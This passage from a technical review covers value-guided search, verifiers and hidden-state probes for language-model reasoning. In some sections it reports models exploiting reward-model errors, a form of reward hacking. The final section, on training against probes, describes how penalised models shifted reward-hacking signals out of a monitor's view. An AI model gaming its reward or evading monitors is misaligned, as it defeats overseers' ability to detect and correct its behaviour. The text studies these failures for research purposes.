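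These experiments are also dated, since the policy in the sentiment and toxicity tests was GPT-2 large. The method is slow: with S simulations per token and a critic as large as the policy, it takes roughly 2S times as long as ordinary sampling. At the 50 simulations per token used for sentiment, it would take roughly 100 times as long, before any savings from reusing parts of the tree.

### From tokens to steps

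A search tree that branches at every token grows too fast to be practical for long solutions. With 50 candidates at each position, even a 20-token text has 50^20 possible versions, about 10^34. Methods for mathematical reasoning therefore usually treat a whole step as one move. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, a 2026 paper on making such searches faster, describes each node as a partial solution from which the model samples several possible next steps. Branching by step makes the tree shallower, but unlike chess moves, the possible steps can't all be listed, so the search is limited to those the model samples.

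While developing R1, DeepSeek tried using a value model to guide tree search, but Guo and colleagues reported in January 2025 that it had not worked at scale. The team prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, then used Monte Carlo tree search guided by a pre-trained value model to find answers to training problems. They trained both the policy and the value model on the results and repeated the process, much as DeepMind had done with AlphaZero.

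They describe two obstacles. The space of possible texts is so large that they had to limit the number of branches per node, and the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model guided every step, so its quality limited the quality of the data, and it was hard to train well enough for the cycle to keep improving.

DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps with a process reward model. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. The policy learned to exploit the reward model's errors, and retraining that model took additional resources. The team concluded that the benefits did not justify the overhead in large-scale reinforcement learning.

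The report gives no numbers for these attempts, so we can't tell how close they came to succeeding. Guo and colleagues failed to use search to train successively better models, but they say that MCTS can still improve answers when paired with a pre-trained value model, and that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers.

Another proposed reason that values are hard to learn for long reasoning is that the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. The value function is still well defined, since it already averages over possible revisions. But a model that usually catches its errors is about as likely to succeed after a bad step as after a good one, so a search gains less from choosing between them.

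*DeepSearch* (2025) has since built tree search into RLVR training, and its 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks with 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. Search during training can therefore help a smaller model, but this result doesn't show that it would have helped a model of R1's size.

### Searching over long reasoning

*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that value guidance helps reasoning models. Its method scores blocks of 4,096 tokens, regardless of their content, to avoid having to define steps.

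The training data for the value model began as solutions to 45,000 problems from R1-Distill models of four sizes. These solutions were cut at random points, and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model finished them, which gave 2.5 million labelled solutions. The value model, also with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to predict whether a solution would end up correct, incorrect or unfinished. Its score is the predicted probability of "correct", so it estimates the value function of the small R1-Distill model that finished the solutions.

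During search, the model writes two versions of the next block for each partial solution, and the value model's scores determine which to keep. Several searches run in parallel, and a vote among their solutions decides the final answer, with each vote weighted by the solution's value. Suppose two solutions give the right answer with values of 0.8, and three give the same wrong answer with values of 0.4. A plain vote picks the wrong answer by 3 to 2, while the weighted vote picks the right one by 1.6 to 1.2.

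Wang and colleagues compared this with majority voting over complete solutions, using nearly the same amount of computation for each. With a budget of N, the model writes roughly as much text as it would in N independent solutions. Scoring adds less than 1% to the computation because the value model runs only at the end of each block. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of 30 competition problems.

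| R1-Distill model | Budget N | Majority vote | Value-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| 7B | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| 14B | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% |

For the smallest model, weighting the votes without any search gave 43.2% accuracy. So 3.5 points of the 6-point gain came from judging complete solutions, and only 2.5 from guiding their generation. The values did help the search, since accuracy was lower at every budget when the researchers picked blocks at random but kept the weighted vote.

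Some of the benefit may have come from avoiding unfinished solutions. Up to half of the small model's ordinary solutions hit the length limit, and the value model had learned to give such attempts low scores. Guided solutions were 12% shorter on average.

The advantage shrank for the 14B model, which scored lower on AIME 2025 with search (59.6%) than with a majority vote (67.0%), a gap of about two problems out of 30. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model's reasoning was too unlike the value model's training data. The training target was also wrong for guiding the 14B model, which may easily finish a partial solution that the 1.5B model can't.

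Value-guided search also helps agents. *KARL* (2026) trained a value model on an agent's attempts at BrowseComp-Plus, a test with short factual answers. A value-weighted vote beat a plain vote on this test too, and both beat picking the single attempt with the highest value. The search also found more of the relevant documents, although the value model had not been trained to predict whether an attempt would find them.

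### Why more search can make answers worse

A value network sometimes overrates bad candidates, and a search that picks the highest score is more likely to choose an overrated one when it considers more candidates. Suppose one candidate in ten is good and always scores 0.8, while each bad one has a 1% chance of wrongly scoring 0.95 and otherwise scores below 0.8. The highest score belongs to a bad candidate about 9% of the time among 10 candidates and 84% of the time among 200, even though the value network is equally accurate in both cases.

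Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that guiding beam search over solution steps helped when it generated one solution per problem but hurt when it generated many. One of their scorers was a value model, trained to predict whether a partial solution would reach the right answer. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. With one solution per problem, guidance raised coverage on the MATH dataset by 7 to 23 points, depending on difficulty. With 32 solutions, it lowered coverage by 3 points on the easiest problems and 24 on the hardest. When the hardest problems were left out of training, guidance lowered coverage on them by 33 points.

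To find the cause, Yu and colleagues sampled continuations from the candidates at each step. In 77 to 89% of failed searches, the model had proposed steps that could still lead to the right answer, but the value model had rejected all of them.

The search generated eight candidates for every partial solution it kept, so it wrote several times as much text as independent sampling to produce the same number of finished solutions. A comparison at equal computation would have been even less favourable to the search. However, coverage favours independent sampling, because varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one and coverage doesn't require anyone to identify it. Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy of one final answer, so both studies can be right.

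*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) reports the same weakness on two test sets outside the scorer's training data, OlympiadBench and SciQA. Beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, in some cases starting at a budget of only three. Each test used just 100 questions, so the exact budget at which accuracy starts to fall is uncertain.

Several of Wang and colleagues' design choices probably limit this problem. Blocks much shorter than 4,096 tokens gave worse results, possibly because each additional choice is another chance to follow an error. Running separate searches kept one bad score from eliminating every good solution. Search brought no clear benefit when the value model alone chose the final answer instead of weighting a vote.

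Majority voting has a different weakness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the chance that more than half of N independent attempts are right when each is right with probability p:

P = Σ (N choose k) p^k (1 − p)^(N − k), summed over k > N/2.

If each attempt has probability p = 0.6 of being correct, the chance that most of five independent attempts are correct is 68%, and it approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. For p = 0.4 the chance is 32% and falls towards zero, so voting fails if most attempts agree on the same wrong answer. Value guidance therefore helps most when correct solutions are a minority that the value model can recognise. On problems the model usually solves, a plain vote is hard to beat and needs no value model. Voting alone raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 79.8% to 86.7%.

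Search also takes computation that could have produced more attempts. Generating text in branches that are later abandoned usually takes more of this computation than running the scorer, and repeated sampling would have turned that text into finished answers. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds a small network that learns exploration counts for the search, and this took only 5 to 7% of the search time, mostly to compute the hidden states the network reads.

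### What a gain from search reveals about the policy

When an added value function improves the answers, the policy's token choices must not have used all the value information. For example, when Snell and colleagues used ILQL on the question game with the yes/no penalty, reweighting by the learned values during generation averaged −5.57, while a policy trained with the same values averaged −5.96.

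This would be expected even of an ideal policy, because training with a penalty for drifting from the reference model keeps the policy from fully exploiting its values. In the earlier example with success rates of 80% and 20%, the optimal policy still chose the worse token 36% of the time. A search with the same value function could avoid that token.

Insufficient training can also leave a gap between the policy's results with and without search. Liu and colleagues found that continuing PPO for nine times as many additional steps raised the share of positive continuations to 86.3%, almost the same as with search, although the text was less fluent. But search still helped a policy trained for four times as many additional steps, raising its success rate from 75.5% to 96.2%.

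The policy's hidden states may already have contained the information behind these gains. Token probabilities express only which token to write next, and a hidden state can contain a good forecast that has little effect on that choice. Results from separate value networks are also inconclusive. Wang and colleagues' value model learned from 2.5 million graded solutions, so it may have picked up information about success that the policy never learned, or it may have relearned what the policy's hidden states already contained.

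*Alphamath almost zero*, a 2024 paper on tree search for mathematics, added a single linear layer to the language model to produce values. Sharing a network in this way doesn't by itself show that the policy already contained the information needed to estimate success. If training also adjusts the rest of the network, it may add that information. To find out, researchers would have to freeze the policy, fit only a small probe to its hidden states, and compare that probe with a separate value network on the same partial solutions.

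## Can a model's own hidden states replace a separate critic or verifier?

If a policy's hidden states already encode a good estimate of its chance of success, a small probe on them should be able to replace a separately trained network. The evidence is better for critics than for verifiers. In reinforcement learning, a linear probe has done as well as a critic the size of the policy. For choosing among finished answers, probes can compete with much larger models that read the text, but they often add little to a majority vote or to the model's own token probabilities.

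### A baseline from the policy's own states

Choi and colleagues built a training method called POISE around such a probe. The probe predicts the policy's success rate on a prompt, and this prediction serves as the baseline that training subtracts from the reward. The probe reads a finished rollout and takes three kinds of input from it:

- the average hidden state over the last few tokens of the prompt
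- the average hidden state over the last few tokens of the reasoning
- the model's average uncertainty about its next token, measured as entropy, over the whole output, the reasoning and the final answer.

The probe is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. For Qwen3-4B, its input is 5,123 numbers, all from a computation that training already requires.

The target for each rollout is the average reward of the other rollouts from the same prompt. If four rollouts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the target is 1/3 for the first and 2/3 for the second. During reinforcement learning there are only two rollouts per prompt, so the target is the other rollout's reward. That single reward is a noisy target, but the regression averages out the noise over thousands of recent examples.

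The probe therefore doesn't learn to predict whether the particular rollout it is given will succeed. A perfect probe would give every rollout from the same prompt the same score. Prompt difficulty is a confound for most success probes, but a baseline has to measure it.

### Why the baseline must come from another rollout

In the policy-gradient update, (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x), a baseline b that depends only on the prompt x contributes zero on average. If the probe also uses the answer y, the baseline becomes b(y), and the average of b(y) ∇ log π(y | x) is the gradient of the expected probe score. Subtracting it makes training increase E[r − b(y)] instead of E[r]. Training then penalizes answers that the probe rates highly, which are often correct.

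In the earlier toy case, the model chooses between a right answer A and a wrong answer B with equal probability, and the correct average update is 0.25. Suppose a probe scores A at 0.7 and B at 0.2. Sampling A gives an update of (1 − 0.7) × 0.5 = 0.15, and sampling B gives (0 − 0.2) × (−0.5) = 0.10. The average is 0.125, half the correct value. A probe that scored both answers perfectly, with 1 for A and 0 for B, would reduce the update to zero.

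POISE avoids this by sampling two independent rollouts, y₁ and y₂, and taking each one's baseline from the other. The average contribution of the baseline then splits into two factors:

E[b(y₂) ∇ log π(y₁ | x)] = E[b(y₂)] × E[∇ log π(y₁ | x)] = 0.

In the toy case, the baseline now averages 0.45 whichever answer it applies to, and the average update returns to 0.25.

Choi and colleagues tested how much this design matters by training Qwen3-4B on mathematics. Average accuracy on seven competition sets was 50.1% with POISE, 47.5% with a probe that read only the prompt, and 40.7% when each rollout supplied its own baseline. The last two versions used one rollout per prompt. The own-rollout version therefore had no second reward to use as a target, so it presumably learned to predict the same reward that its baseline was subtracted from, which would worsen the bias.

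### More prompts, fewer rollouts

The probe also lets training cover more prompts. Suppose each update uses B rollouts, with m from each prompt. The variance of the estimated gradient is

W/B + m × D/B,

where W is the variance among rollouts from the same prompt and D is the variance between the average gradients of different prompts. If W = 4 and D = 1, the total is 6/B with two rollouts per prompt and 12/B with eight. Eight rollouts from one prompt all share that prompt's peculiarities, so they tell the model less about the rest of the training set.

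This calculation assumes an equally good baseline in both cases, but GRPO samples several rollouts because it uses their average reward as the baseline. For a prompt that the model solves 25% of the time, the variance of r − b is 0.19 if b is the exact success rate, 0.21 if b is the average of seven other rewards, and 0.38 if b is a single other reward. POISE is designed to provide a baseline close to the exact rate while sampling only two rollouts.

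The table gives average percentage scores over 17 benchmarks after training on six subjects, including mathematics, code and science. RLOO uses the other rollout's reward as the baseline, so it differs from POISE only in having no probe. DAPO is a refinement of GRPO that skips prompts whose rollouts all earn the same reward.

| Method | Prompts × rollouts per update | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
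| Before this training | | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO | 256 × 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 64 × 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| PPO with a full-size critic | 512 × 1 | 57.2 | 49.3 |
| POISE | 256 × 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

The comparison with RLOO suggests that the probe adds about 1.6 points. RLOO roughly matched DAPO even though its baseline was much noisier, which supports the argument for using more prompts. POISE beat DAPO by 1.4 and 2.0 points on the two models, although DAPO was slightly better on mathematics with Qwen3-4B. POISE's lead over PPO is under one point for both models and could be due to chance variation between training runs. The better argument for POISE over PPO is that it avoids the memory a full-size critic needs for its parameters, gradients and optimizer.

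### An unequal comparison with the critic

Choi and colleagues also compared the probe with separately trained critics on new prompts, using four policies and five datasets. The probe's predictions correlated better with measured success rates in 18 of the 20 policy-dataset pairs and had smaller errors in 16. The largest policy was GPT-OSS-120B, so information about success can still be decoded from the hidden states of a fairly large model.

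However, these critics received only the prompt, while the probe also received a complete attempt at it. On mathematics with Qwen3-4B, the critic's correlation was 0.68. In a separate test of the probe's inputs on the same kind of data, the correlation was 0.83 with all inputs, 0.82 with the reasoning states alone, 0.78 with token uncertainty alone and 0.57 with the prompt states alone. A probe given only the prompt would therefore probably have had a lower correlation than the critic. Token uncertainty, which doesn't require hidden states, is enough to achieve most of the full probe's correlation.

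The critics also had only 4,096 training examples, which is few for fine-tuning an entire language model, and one had a correlation of just 0.06 on a coding dataset. PPO's critic is a fairer comparison because it reads the partial answer and trains throughout the run, and the final results in that comparison were close. POISE shows that a policy's internal signals contain a good estimate of a problem's difficulty once the policy has tried to solve it, but not that they contain more than a well-trained critic could learn.

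### Choosing among finished answers

A verifier has to rank attempts at the same problem, which the POISE probe never learns to do. Earlier probes used for this include the dopamine probe, which guided search, and Kirin's probe, which chose among four answers but did no better than a selector based on length and format.

*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) trains a verifier called LiLaVe on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. LiLaVe uses decision trees to score the hidden states of five layers at each of the last 16 tokens, then averages the 80 scores. On MATH500 it had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.67 for token probabilities and 0.79 for the model's stated confidence. Two text verifiers with 8 billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.90 after training on more than 250,000 examples, while LiLaVe had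 about 5,000 per dataset. LiLaVe trained on GSM8K also transferred to variants of those problems, with an AUROC of 0.84 on a version with altered names and numbers and 0.78 on a harder version with extra conditions.

These AUROCs pool attempts at different problems, so they partly reflect how hard each problem is, which doesn't help to choose among answers to one problem. When LiLaVe picked one answer from up to 16, it did worse than a plain majority vote at the larger sample sizes. Piotrowski and colleagues suspect this happened because LiLaVe scored some wrong answers too highly, which is also a problem in large searches. Weighting each vote by its LiLaVe score gave the best accuracy on all four datasets, but the gain over a plain vote was small on two of them.

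LiLaVe was more useful for deciding when to use more computation. The model wrote one answer, then sampled more for a vote only if the first answer's LiLaVe score was low. When computation was limited, this method was more accurate than voting on every problem. It can work even if the verifier measures only the problem's difficulty.

Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, removed the incentive to learn difficulty. They trained a verifier with about 2 million parameters on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same problem, minimising the average of

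log(1 + e^(−(s_right − s_wrong))),

where s is the verifier's score. The loss falls only when the right answer scores higher than the wrong one, so adding a constant to every score for a problem changes nothing. The verifier reads the last layer's hidden states at the end of each reasoning step.

When choosing among eight answers from Qwen3 models, a verifier that read the model's hidden states matched or beat a 55-million-parameter text verifier in 15 of 16 settings. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model was about as good on GSM8K and better on harder problems. In a separate comparison, a text-only version had a within-problem AUROC of 0.52, and every version that read hidden states did better. This is good evidence that hidden states help distinguish attempts at the same problem. The text may contain the same information, but a small text verifier has to learn to interpret mathematics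 from scratch, while the hidden states come from a model that already can.

### Scoring steps with a small probe

In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) built a probe that scores individual steps. It is a small transformer with fewer than 10 million parameters that reads either the hidden states or a combination of attention and token probabilities. The process reward models it was compared with have up to 810 times as many parameters. For the training data, either DeepSeek-R1 or the model itself labeled each step right or wrong, with access to the reference answer. The probe therefore estimates whether a step is correct rather than how likely the attempt is to succeed.

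The probe for Qwen3-8B was trained only on mathematics but also worked well on planning and general questions. Ni and colleagues measured how well it found wrong steps by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a probe catches more errors with fewer false alarms. Outside mathematics, the best version scored 0.67, compared with 0.60 for the best process reward model and 0.37 for guessing. On mathematics, it scored 0.50, compared with 0.51 for the best process reward model. However, a probe can't be used with another language model because it depends on one model's hidden states.

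Better error detection led to modest gains in accuracy. When choosing among five or ten answers, the four versions of the probe averaged 61.9% to 62.8% accuracy over eight datasets, while the best process reward models reached 61.5%. A single answer was right 59.8% of the time, and perfect selection would have reached 72.1%. Ni and colleagues report majority voting for only three datasets. Majority voting matched most of the probes on GSM8K, but the probes beat it on the two sets of general questions, by about 2 points on one and 3 to 5 on the other.

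The probe lost its overall advantage over token confidence when Qwen3-1.7B wrote long reasoning in its own format. Choosing by either method gave 60.6% on average, and token confidence needs no training because it uses the probabilities the model gave its tokens. The probe was about four points better on mathematics and six points worse on general questions.

### A verifier with no trained weights

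The simplest design comes from Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, later published as *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2026). For each attempt, they subtract the hidden states at the start of the reasoning from those at the end, in every layer. They average these differences over 10,000 correct attempts to get a reference point for success. A new attempt scores better the closer its difference is to that point:

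distance = average over layers of ‖Δh − Δh_success‖.

They sampled 64 answers to each test question and applied every selection method to the same 64, so the methods needed nearly the same amount of compute. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Token confidence" is DeepConf, a method based on token probabilities, and the last column gives the accuracy of a majority vote among the 16 answers closest to the success point.

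| Model and test | One answer | Majority vote | Token confidence | Closest answer | Vote of closest 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 45.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 35.0 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, GPQA | 41.9 | 44.4 | 40.2 | 46.5 | 44.4 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
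| Polaris-4B, GPQA | 55.2 | 56.6 | 55.7 | 52.5 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 75.8 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 54.9 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 56.6 | 62.6 |

Voting among the 16 answers closest to the reference points gave an average accuracy of 69.2%, compared with 65.4% for a plain vote and 64.2% for token confidence. The largest gain, 13.3 points for Nemotron on AIME 2024, represents four problems out of 30. For the strongest model, hidden states and token confidence performed almost equally well. Because the reference points come from mathematics problems, the Polaris gain on GPQA suggests transfer beyond mathematics, but the single closest answer there was less accurate than a random one.

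Transfer looks weaker on a broader set of questions about subjects such as law and physics, for which Liang and colleagues built new reference points. The method correctly classified 60.4% of Nemotron's answers as right or wrong, compared with 54.0% for GPT-4o as a judge. About 68% of these answers appear to have been wrong, based on the paper's counts, so always predicting failure would have been more accurate than either.

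Liang and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning separates right from wrong reasoning more clearly than imitation does. They fed answers from models trained by imitation into models trained by reinforcement learning, then used the latter's hidden states to choose among the answers. Accuracy rose from 76.7% to 80.0% in one case and from 80.0% to 83.3% in another. Each gain is a single AIME problem, and the models differ in much more than their training method. If one model's hidden states can be used to identify another model's correct answers, the signal at least partly reflects the quality of the text rather than self-knowledge.

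### When a vote is hard to beat

As with value-guided search, a verifier helps most when correct answers are in the minority. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports this pattern for a learned verifier that is not a hidden-state probe. On GSM8K problems where most sampled answers were correct, voting was right 99.7% of the time and the verifier 92.7%. Where correct answers were in the minority, the verifier did better than voting, which was right only 19% of the time. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, the verifier cut selection errors over all problems from 24.7% to 3.1%.

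With many samples, picking the answer with the highest score is usually the wrong way to use a verifier. In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026), this method was more than 10 points less accurate than weighted voting with 128 attempts per problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a bound that helps explain why small samples are safer. If a verifier wrongly accepts a share f of incorrect answers, choosing an accepted answer from N attempts lowers accuracy by at most N × f, compared with a verifier that accepts the same share of right answers and no wrong ones. With f = 1%, the loss is at most 5 points for five attempts, but for 100 attempts the bound is 100 points, which is too large to be informative.

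### Using a success probe to decide when to ask

A verifier can also determine when a model seeks help. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) had a "student" model pause during its reasoning and write possible questions for a "teacher", which was usually the same model. A small probe read the student's hidden states before and after each question and predicted how often the student would eventually be right. If the lowest prediction was 0.6 or less, the student asked its most promising question and rewrote the current step using the teacher's answer.

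The probe worked best when it read the states both before and after the question, even though the teacher had not yet answered. Its Brier score (the average squared error of its forecasts, so lower is better) ranged from 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.121 for Qwen3-14B. These scores are hard to judge without a comparison predictor. If a model is right 80% of the time, always forecasting 80% gives a Brier score of 0.16 against individual outcomes, and this kind of constant forecast scores better as the model becomes more accurate.

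Detecting trouble rarely led to a better answer. With the probe alone, 30% of interventions were on problems the student had originally got wrong. The share was 51% when a process reward model also had to flag the step, and 21% with no filter, though the last figure is for MATH500 only. Accuracy on the affected problems changed by −1.3 points with the probe alone, +0.2 with the probe and reward model together, and −0.4 with no filter.

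With both filters, accuracy rose by 19 points on the 28 problems where all five original answers had agreed on a wrong result, but fell by 14 points on the 135 where all five had been right. Some of both changes would occur even if the model were asked no question, because a perfect score in five attempts can only fall and a score of zero can only rise. Overall, there was no useful net gain. Luo and colleagues conclude that being able to detect a failing attempt does not mean being able to rescue it. Yuan and colleagues found much the same when they asked models to revise their solutions.

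### Training against a probe

Using a probe as part of the reward is riskier than using it to choose among answers, because the model can change in ways that make the probe wrong. The most direct evidence is *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study by the interpretability company Goodfire. Its reinforcement learning experiments on language models penalized signs of harmfulness and of reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task), but did not test a probe for success.

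If c(y) is the penalty that a probe assigns to an answer y, the gradient of the expected penalty has two parts:

E[c(y) ∇ log π(y | x)] + E[∇c(y)].

When a training penalty depends on a probe's score of the model's hidden states, the update has two parts. The first changes which answers the model writes. The second changes the hidden states that accompany a given answer, so it can lower the penalty without changing the answer's text. Developers can block the second part by treating the probe's score as a fixed number during the update.

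Fel and colleagues found that training with both parts allowed still suppressed reward hacking, but the original probe became much worse at detecting it. When they blocked the second part, the original probe stayed largely reliable. In most settings where the original probe failed, the information had moved to a different direction, and a new linear probe trained on the changed model could recover it.

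In other cases, the information disappeared from the layer or remained in a form that no linear probe could read. For example, suppose harmful texts are split evenly between +1 and −1 along some direction, while harmless ones lie at 0. Both groups have the same average, so a linear probe can't separate them, but the square of the position can. For harmfulness, the safest option tested was to read the answers with a frozen copy of the original model. This reduced harmful output more than continually updated probes did at the same usefulness, and it kept the trained model easier to monitor.

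POISE largely avoids this problem. No gradient passes through its probe, and a rollout's baseline never depends on that rollout, so training does not reward the policy for changing its own score. The version in which each rollout supplied its own baseline did create an incentive to change the score, because it penalized answers the probe rated highly, and it had by far the worst results.

Using a success probe directly as a reward would give the policy an incentive to produce hidden states that the probe scores highly, whether or not the answer is correct. Blocking the gradient through the probe would not remove this incentive, because the policy could still learn to write in whatever style scores well, such as announcing a final answer with confidence. Correcting the probe would require retraining it on reliably graded answers, and developers who can grade answers reliably can reward correctness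 directly instead.
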